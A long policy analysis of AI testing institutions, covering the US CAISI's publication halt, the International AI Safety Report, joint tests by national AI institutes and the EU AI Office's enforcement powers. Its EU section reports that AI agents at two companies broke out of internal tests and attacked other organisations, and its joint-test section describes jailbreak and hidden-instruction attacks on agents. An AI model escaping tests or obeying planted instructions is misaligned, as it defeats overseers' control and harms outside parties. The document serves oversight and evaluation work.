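In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reports, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

A part-time leader can keep routine tests going, but the centre also has to persuade companies to share unreleased models and other agencies to share secrets. Both will be harder for someone who also runs the rest of NIST. The dismissal may also discourage good candidates, particularly those who have worked for a company the White House dislikes. Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for one of a few companies.

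### What stopped, and when

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the instruction, and says the halt would last until the government had implemented an executive order of 2 June. Under the executive order, security agencies would run a classified system of model evaluation.

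The Standing, a little-known outlet, claimed that the centre had published more than 40 evaluations, which is almost certainly wrong. NIST said the centre had completed 40, and judging by NIST's lists, only about five had been published. Most of the centre's results were therefore private before anyone ordered a halt.

Better evidence for the halt comes from a Republican senator, who had little reason to invent a problem under a president of his own party. On 30 June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In it, Budd (2026) argues that publishing more of the centre's research would help American companies that build models and benchmarks.

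But the halt wasn't total. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than two weeks after Budd's letter, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, which the centre had been told to write about under the Action Plan, or approved these two reports individually. Both explanations fit the record, and under either one the public would learn little about American models.

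Khanna made a narrower complaint in his letter of 13 August, objecting that the centre no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate information (Khanna, 2026). He also asked Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack of Permanent Leadership*, 2026). The September 2025 evaluation measured propaganda, and the GLM-5.2 assessment did not. But the May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 had already left that measure out, so the June order can't be the whole explanation.

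The centre published its guidance on agent incidents on 16 October, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad if taken literally. The guidance doesn't include test results for any particular model, so its publication is consistent with a halt on model assessments, and nothing suggests that those had resumed by early November.

### Reporting to the White House

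The most serious claim in the Associated Press report is that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The report doesn't identify the office, and no public document confirms the arrangement. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The vacancy and the halt are better established, because members of Congress described them in letters before the report appeared.

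Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration's emphasis on national security and secrecy was overshadowing risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. Neither Singh nor Toh gave an example of a finding that had been changed.

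On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the US in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. The Associated Press reports that some people think moving the centre's staff closer to the president could bring them more influence and perhaps more money.

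Coordination was a problem. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force after Anthropic released Claude Mythos in the spring, but weeks later the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. A central office could have arranged that access sooner. This is a good reason for the centre to share its results with the White House, but coordination doesn't require the White House to decide which results anyone else may see.

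The centre was never fully independent. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and in 2025 that secretary rewrote the centre's mission. Reporting to the White House would still increase the risk of interference. An office that receives findings first and controls whether they are published could soften them without anyone outside knowing.

The centre published some results for GLM-5.2 while keeping dangerous test questions secret. It could report on American models in the same way.

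In August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The deadline for setting up a voluntary review process had passed the week before.

### The case for a larger centre

IFP proposes raising the centre's budget to $84 million a year, roughly what the UK institute gets. It talked to people at leading testing organisations, then estimated the cost of the work the Action Plan assigns to the centre. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Running the tests and monitoring AI progress would cost $13.7 million, sharing findings and coordinating with industry $10.2 million, and bringing in more technical experts $3.5 million. Support staff, computing and contracts make up the rest.

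IFP also describes a "limited" version of the centre that would cost $26 million. It could run the centre's main tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for chemical and biological risks, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The president requested a similar amount, $27 million, for fiscal 2027. Such a large increase suggests that the administration does not want the centre to decline, although it drew up the request before the spring's most capable models came out.

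OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre, which would help with staffing. But the centre would still need a director, and the halt would still be in place. IFP assumes in its budget that the centre will share its findings widely, so part of the money would be wasted if the White House kept them secret. IFP argues mainly from what a larger centre could do. Its estimate is a reasonable guide to the work's cost, but weaker evidence of how much risk the work would remove.

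Congress could also protect the centre by writing its duties into law. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators introduced in 2024, would have done this for the original institute, but that Congress ended without passing it. The EPIC Act, which IFP supports, would instead create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including the centre's. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships, but it wouldn't stop a president from dismissing the director or withholding a report. Company donations could also add to worries about the centre's closeness to industry.

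Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is also reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Those changes would give the government more information about the companies but wouldn't legally guarantee the centre's independence. Before they could become law, the new committee chairs will be able to subpoena the centre's unpublished assessments and compare them with whatever the White House has released.

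## The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes

In June 2026 the White House could halt the US centre's publications because the centre is part of the US government. A single government would find it harder to stop publications from a project that many countries share. Two such projects came out of the early AI summits. One is the International AI Safety Report, a regular report by scientists on the risks of advanced AI. The other is a network of ten national bodies that meet, run joint tests and write guidance.

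### A report that scientists control

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The *International AI Safety Report*, as it is now called, summarises existing research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. The UK institute provides the secretariat, which organises the drafting and review.

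Bengio leads the writers and senior advisers, most of them academics. Governments choose only the expert advisory panel. For the first edition, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members to it. China nominated a member, although it doesn't belong to the network of institutes. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

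Government delegates approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for governments to disown the result. By contrast, Bengio's team published the first edition of the International AI Safety Report about six months after Bletchley, without needing any government to approve its text. The February 2026 edition was published even though the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back it.

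The International AI Safety Report states where experts disagree and why. This suits a subject like biological misuse, where evidence is limited, but readers often can't tell whether "some experts" means a few people or many.

### How its account of biology changed

The interim edition came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. They saw that models were getting better at life science, but judged that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did.

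The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, expressed more concern. New models had written better technical plans than people with PhDs, and OpenAI had raised its own rating of biological and chemical risk from low to medium. But the report still described the models' practical value for novices as uncertain.

AI was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the team began to publish short updates. The first, in October 2025, cited a model that had outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. The second update, that November, covered safeguards and how companies manage risk.

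The February 2026 edition kept the October judgement and added evidence on specialised biological tools. Researchers had surveyed 375 of these tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards. The report could not establish how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back.

So the text changed mainly because models did better on questions and written plans, and because companies became more cautious. The companies' caution is weak evidence of danger, because a company that "can't rule out" a risk may have found something alarming or may just not have done the laboratory study that would settle the matter. The best public laboratory study, by Hong and colleagues, came out too late for the February edition. Its modest result for novices doing laboratory work bears directly on the question that edition left open, and the next edition should state how much weight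 the result deserves.

### Ten members and a new name

The network of institutes began its work in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US was the first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, the members agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development.

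The network's members also agreed that a risk assessment should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. At the launch, governments and charities promised more than $11 million, all of it for research on synthetic content such as fake images. Chemical and biological testing went instead to the TRAINS task force, which includes only American agencies.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The change reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name describes the members' work up to then,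 which had mostly been on methods of measurement.

### The first joint test

Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean member institutes ran a pilot to find out whether three teams would get the same results. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public question sets that they knew were too easy for it.

On school maths problems, Singapore's score was at first more than five points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could run before the software cut it off.

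| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, % correct | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The reading gap came from differences in the instructions given to the model, so fixing bugs could not close it. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. Both approaches are valid, since basic instructions test how well the model works for an ordinary user, while the American approach is better for finding the most it can do. But if a government had required extra precautions for any model that scored 80 or more, only the American team's result would have triggered them.

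The US centre also ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The centre gave the model examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise used them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, every member except the US. Singapore led the work and ran the main tests, on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Other institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and marked the answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin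 and Telugu.

On average, human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though all the languages came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. Jailbreaks were the most effective way past the safeguards.

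The more useful finding is that a third AI model, grading the same answers, disagreed with the human graders more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. In Japanese it disagreed on 18.9% of answers, more than the gap between the two models being tested. Errors of that size could reverse the ranking if they fell mostly on one model. The grader's most common mistake was to pass answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

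A test of what is illegal or offensive can't be quite the same in two countries, even with human markers. When Canada's institute handled Cantonese, its translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but its markers judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer described anything wrong.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, this time testing AI agents. They published the results in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore and one by the UK.

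Singapore's strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. It tested two unnamed models on three kinds of task: plainly malicious requests, innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and innocent requests that were easy to carry out carelessly. The larger model behaved acceptably about 46% of the time on average, and the smaller one about 23%. The rates were far higher in the earlier exercise, where models only had to respond in conversation.

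A low score here doesn't always mean danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools badly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in technical failure. Mistaking a model's lack of ability for safety is a more serious error. Canadian markers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and attributed this to the models often failing to carry out the Farsi instructions. Those models would become more dangerous in Farsi as they improved. Testers of biological risk face the same problem when a model fails a task that a slightly better version would complete.

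There were only 156 tasks for each model in each language. For a score near 50%, the usual margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 156) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points either way

Seah and colleagues ran each combination only once, so even the larger model's gap between English (57.1%) and Farsi (47.4%) could be partly luck. They sensibly put more weight on the kinds of mistake they saw than on the exact figures.

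The UK's strand shows how misleading a single run can be. The UK's institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. On the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the puzzles, and the other model did so for 49%.

The teams then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more than expected, appearing in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which accounted for four failures in ten attempts.

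Seah and colleagues' summary contradicts their detailed results. In the detailed results, one model got worse when they raised its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, and the other barely changed. In the summary they swap the two models, so somebody who followed it would tune the wrong one. The error is small, but joint checking is supposed to catch errors of this kind.

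### No joint test of biology

None of the three exercises tested biological misuse. The closest was the pilot's general-knowledge test, which includes some ordinary academic biology among dozens of subjects. The guidance the members finished in July 2026 doesn't fill the gap either.

Part of the reason is that the members have different jobs. Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and concentrates on the products people use. Its paper *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that too much research has gone into bare models and too little into the applications built on them. This focus gives the institute more reason to study leaks by a customer-service agent than to study whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

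Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body for computing and cybersecurity, and brings together the work of several ministries. It has written general guides to safety testing. In the second exercise, it also ran its own tests in Japanese to check Singapore's results. The prompts it used included a set from Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

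The US centre differs from the other institutes in the network because its duties include biosecurity and it can call on other agencies through TRAINS. In CAISI (2026), an account of the December meeting, the centre promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A joint test of weapons risks would pair American teams who can consult weapons scientists with Japanese and Singaporean teams whose shared work has been on language, fraud and privacy. Japan and Singapore have excellent biologists, but their AI institutes are not organised around them.

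### Why the secrets don't travel

Even members with the right staff would struggle to share the material. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the think tank IAPS, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised before the network's launch that methods for testing national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence.

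A rough count shows how far this would narrow the group. Ten members make 45 possible pairs:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

Four of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but they account for only six of the 45 possible pairs. Other pairs have security agreements, but these differ in what they cover. Sharing a secret with all ten would mean meeting the rules of the strictest government, and the secret would be only as safe as the least secure computer system holding it.

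Adan and colleagues warn that a developer may be less willing to let one institute test its model if nine others will hear the results. An institute with access therefore has its own reason not to share them.

Canada's institute has suggested that testers share different levels of detail with different groups. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its staff say that testers should share datasets on chemical and biological weapons only with carefully vetted people who need them. They say everyone else should get a description of how the testers built and checked the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples. They would let testers send details of jailbreaks to the model's developer and to members of the network.

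The distinction between jailbreaks and knowledge of how to make a weapon makes sense. A developer can often block a jailbreak once it knows about it, so telling more defenders usually helps, but no comparable fix exists for weapons knowledge.

But a description may not be enough to make results comparable. In the pilot, three teams got different results on the same public school maths questions, and they found out why only by reading one another's code and transcripts. They wouldn't be able to read the transcripts of a classified biology test. One institute might report that a model is dangerous and another that it isn't, and neither would know whether the difference came from the model or from a cut-off setting in the software.

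The members could partly solve this problem with harmless questions. For example, the British and Japanese institutes could both run a shared set on ordinary laboratory biology, discuss the differences until their scores matched, and then use the same software settings for their own secret sets. They still couldn't check each other's questions, but they could rule out the kind of error that the pilot found. This would cost little and need nobody's clearance.

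### Guidance, and whose standards

The network published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. The members wrote it for outside testers who work for businesses and governments. They advise these testers to decide first what a test is for, to try hard to bring out what the model can do, to record every change they make along the way, and to check automatic marks against human ones on a representative sample.

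This advice is sound, and some of it matches problems the members had in their own exercises. But it leaves out most of what matters for biology, including tests of safeguards, agents, expert-level skills and human uplift. For uplift studies, the members refer readers to suggestions from RAND, an American research institute. A tester could use the guidance to run a biology question set well, but not to find out whether a novice could use the answers. Agents are the next topic, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

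The guidance isn't a formal standard. Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose members vote on them over several years. Adan and colleagues wanted the network to build agreement among technical people first, and thought it should start with safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Only three companies had published one at the time. Adan and colleagues would have left it to politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

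I think they were right about the division of labour, but it is hard to maintain. A safety framework for biology has to set the level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. An institute can measure how many more novices succeed with a model's help, but somebody then has to decide whether a rise from 2% to 9% is too much. The network has so far avoided such decisions. Its guidance covers how to run a test, but not even how to interpret the results.

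A second worry is that the strongest members may write the rules. The network's members say their guidance builds most notably on a draft by NIST, and CAISI was pleased that the early consensus reflected "many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". That could be because the American draft was good, but a country with a small institute is still mostly agreeing to somebody else's text. Kenya contributed its own set of ten fraud tasks to the third exercise, which is a better model for smaller members than being asked to comment on a draft.

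### Should China take part?

China is the hardest case because it builds some of the most capable open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. If Chinese testers missed a dangerous ability before release, every other country would be exposed to it too.

Adan and colleagues recognise that the US and its allies may not want the Chinese government to take part. They propose several levels of membership, with full voting rights for countries that have established institutes and looser roles for others. Chinese scientists, university centres or research organisations could join as associates or observers and work on particular projects. AI companies would also be observers, to limit their influence.

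The case against admitting Chinese observers is mostly about leaks and trust. Techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities during testing can also help build better models. The US would probably share less in any group that included China, and it might leave. Losing the US would hurt the network more than adding a few Chinese observers would help it.

The risk depends on the subject, though. The network publishes its guidance, so Chinese testers can already read it. China takes part in the formal standards bodies and has had a nominee on Bengio's panel. Letting Chinese researchers join a working group on statistics, or help mark answers in Mandarin (which Australia tested in the second exercise), would reveal very little. Sharing biological question sets would be riskier, but most current members shouldn't see those either. It therefore seems worth giving China an observer's role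 in harmless projects but not full membership, at least until the members agree on a way to keep sensitive work separate.

### Who has used any of this?

There are few clear examples of a government acting on either project. The best-known use of Bengio's report is the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, in which a large group of researchers built on it to set priorities for safety research. Bengio's report may have shaped ministers' beliefs, and a report that 30 governments helped to review is harder to dismiss than a company's blog post. But it's hard to name a biosecurity decision that would have gone differently without it. DNA screening rules and company safeguards have other, better-documented origins.

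There is less evidence that the joint testing exercises have influenced decisions. Japan AISI announced the results of the second and third in *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, which credits ten countries, although the reports themselves name nine participants. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's role as contributing expertise and doesn't tie the results to any decision. The Australian government published the new guidance on its own website in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which makes the guidance easier to find but doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

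The institutes use one another's work. When the British, Australian and European teams ran their hacking tests, they used the US centre's version of the harder puzzles, even though the US wasn't listed as taking part. Sharing test code saves money and makes results easier to compare.

The guidance could matter more where a law already requires good testing. A footnote in it cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer that has signed the code needs to show that its evaluations meet that description, and an obvious way to do so would be to follow guidance that the EU's AI Office helped to write.

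## The EU AI Office and testing backed by law

The EU's AI Office does much of the work of an AI safety institute and belongs to the international network, but it also enforces a law. The Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a company for refusing the Office's requests, whereas a company can refuse the UK institute's requests without penalty.

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission designed the Office around the EU's AI Act and gave it an institute's duties only when governments announced the network in 2024. The Office started with €46.5 million from existing budgets. More than 100 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The think tank suggested that the Office stick to enforcement and leave the scientific work to a new institution.

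### Which models the law covers

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the example of lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

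The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay covers OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which novices used in the 2025 biology trials.

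The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do so. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

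### What developers must do about biology

The code's safety chapter turns the legal duty into a sequence of steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

A company starts by identifying the risks. It may decide whether many of them apply to its model, but four are compulsory. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk (CBRN), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore assess biological risk even if it thinks its model is harmless. For each risk, the company then writes scenarios of how it could cause harm.

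Companies should next test for the risk, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They should run quick, often automated, tests at set points during development and make a full assessment before release. The full assessment combines the model's test results with outside evidence, such as published studies and past incidents, to estimate the risk. Where the science is incomplete, companies should also consider where the technology is heading, so they can't stop assessing a biological risk just because a laboratory trial was inconclusive.

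The company then judges whether the risk is acceptable. It must define levels of risk in advance, justify them, say which safeguards each level requires, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. The government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 came with no such published rule, whereas a signatory must write one down and show it to the AI Office. But the company itself sets the limit of acceptable risk, so two companies could see the same rise in novices' success and reach opposite conclusions while following their own rules.

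If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Samwald and colleagues recommend precise measures that reduce biosecurity risks without making a model unduly less useful for medical research. They admit that these measures take more technical effort than blunter methods, such as refusing every question about viruses.

Finally, the company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must also monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and review the framework at least once a year.

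The company must also say who is responsible for all this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study the Commission published in October 2026, divides the work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and checking that the system works. The Commission published this legal analysis of the duty more than a year after the code, which suggests that companies could still be unsure how to comply.

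### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting, including nine for the safety chapter. One was Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. About a thousand people took part. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code to 10 July 2025.

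Critics complained that industry had too much influence. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes the drafters' plan to gather comments through a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model providers. The drafters needed the providers' technical knowledge, but those companies would benefit from lighter duties.

The chairs defend the process in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They say they are independent experts who took feedback from providers, civil society and other specialists and had to make "difficult trade-offs". They are hardly neutral judges of their chapter, since they also call it the best framework of its kind in the world.

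Both sides can find support in the finished text. It asks companies to show a regulator their unredacted frameworks and to forecast when their models will become more dangerous. Companies would probably not have volunteered to do either, and Meta disliked the result enough not to sign. But the text also lets companies choose their own acceptable level of risk, as an industry lobbyist would want. That may have been unavoidable, since there is no scientific consensus on what level is acceptable.

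### The powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines. The text of the law, in European Commission's *Article 101*, sets the limit:

maximum fine = 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. Article 101 also applies the 3% limit to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for these.

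The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes well beyond what testers usually get by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's source code and weights (its learned parameters), and for as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests, which the UK institute can only ask for.

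The Commission doesn't test every model before release. Christoph explains that it can evaluate one when the company's documents are insufficient or when its scientific panel issues a formal alert. If a model creates an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, and the company appears at first sight to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening a case.

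### What the Office has done with them

The Office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its legal powers for cases in which those discussions aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by then. More than 30 companies had to explain how they were complying with copyright rules. Others, including some developers of the most advanced models, got questions about safety.

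Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the safety questions the Office sent to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they watch for misuse after release. None of the questions she described was specifically about biology, though the answers could matter a great deal for it.

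Each request was headed "Simple request for information". Developers of general-purpose models have to answer these requests, although Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not answering. The heading is confusing because companies needn't answer a "simple" request under another part of the Act, which covers certain AI products.

In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests at the two companies that summer and attacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office made formal requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a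 result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

| Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
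|---|---|
| Demand information | Requests in August, October and November |
| Evaluate a model | None announced |
| Order changes or restrict a model | None announced |
| Fine a company | None announced |

The Commission may also face a legal fight. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's anonymous sources suggest getting round this by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk. The outcome could also matter for biosecurity, since a company may discover that a model has a dangerous biological ability, or lose control of such a model, long before putting it on sale.

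### Where the biological knowledge would come from

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents among the risks that developers must address. The Office needs biologists as well as engineers to check developers' work, and it is unclear how many biologists it has. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, comes from Oxford's computer science department.

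The Office is short of staff overall. In July 2025 the code's chairs praised its technical experts but said there were too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They cited the UK institute as a model because it seeks out recruits in person, hires quickly and pays technical staff far more than a normal government salary. In May 2026 Christoph still described the unit as small. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a non-profit group, that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

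The workload could also become too large for the staff. The chairs wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or sets priorities, its few specialists could spend their time on models no longer near the frontier.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. But they are experts in AI, so the Office may still have to look elsewhere for virologists. It can hire them through a public tender or choose from a list of approved evaluators.

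Independent evaluators will be difficult to find. The Commission has to consider whether an evaluator has had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. That is a sensible rule, but many of the people who can test frontier models for biological risk learned to do it by working for the companies. The UK institute can consult defence ministry scientists about weapons, whereas the Commission would have to borrow such people from member states.

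The Office doesn't appear to have published a biological test of any model. It helped run the international network's hacking exercise, which shows it can do technical work, but outsiders have no comparable evidence of its ability in biology.

### Does compulsion get better information?

The law gives the Commission far better access to models than any voluntary tester has, but the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation that uses it. The UK institute has spent years testing models by agreement with developers and has published at least the general trend in its biology results.

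The law has probably made companies report some problems sooner. Two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the agent incidents before disclosing the incidents publicly (CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*). Both companies did later tell the public, so the law's only effect may have been that the Commission heard first.

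Legal backing hasn't given the Office a full picture. In November Virkkunen said that companies were reporting incidents as required but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. A fine can make a company hand over what it knows, but Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

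The threat of a fine could also make companies more guarded. Testers learn a lot from informal conversations with the engineers who built a model, and an engineer may speak less freely to someone who could use the answer in a case against the company. Mondaq already advises companies to review their replies carefully before sending them. The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that combining the two roles might make it harder for the Office to win companies' trust. This worry is plausible but unproven, since there is no clear public example of a company telling the UK institute something that it hid from Brussels.

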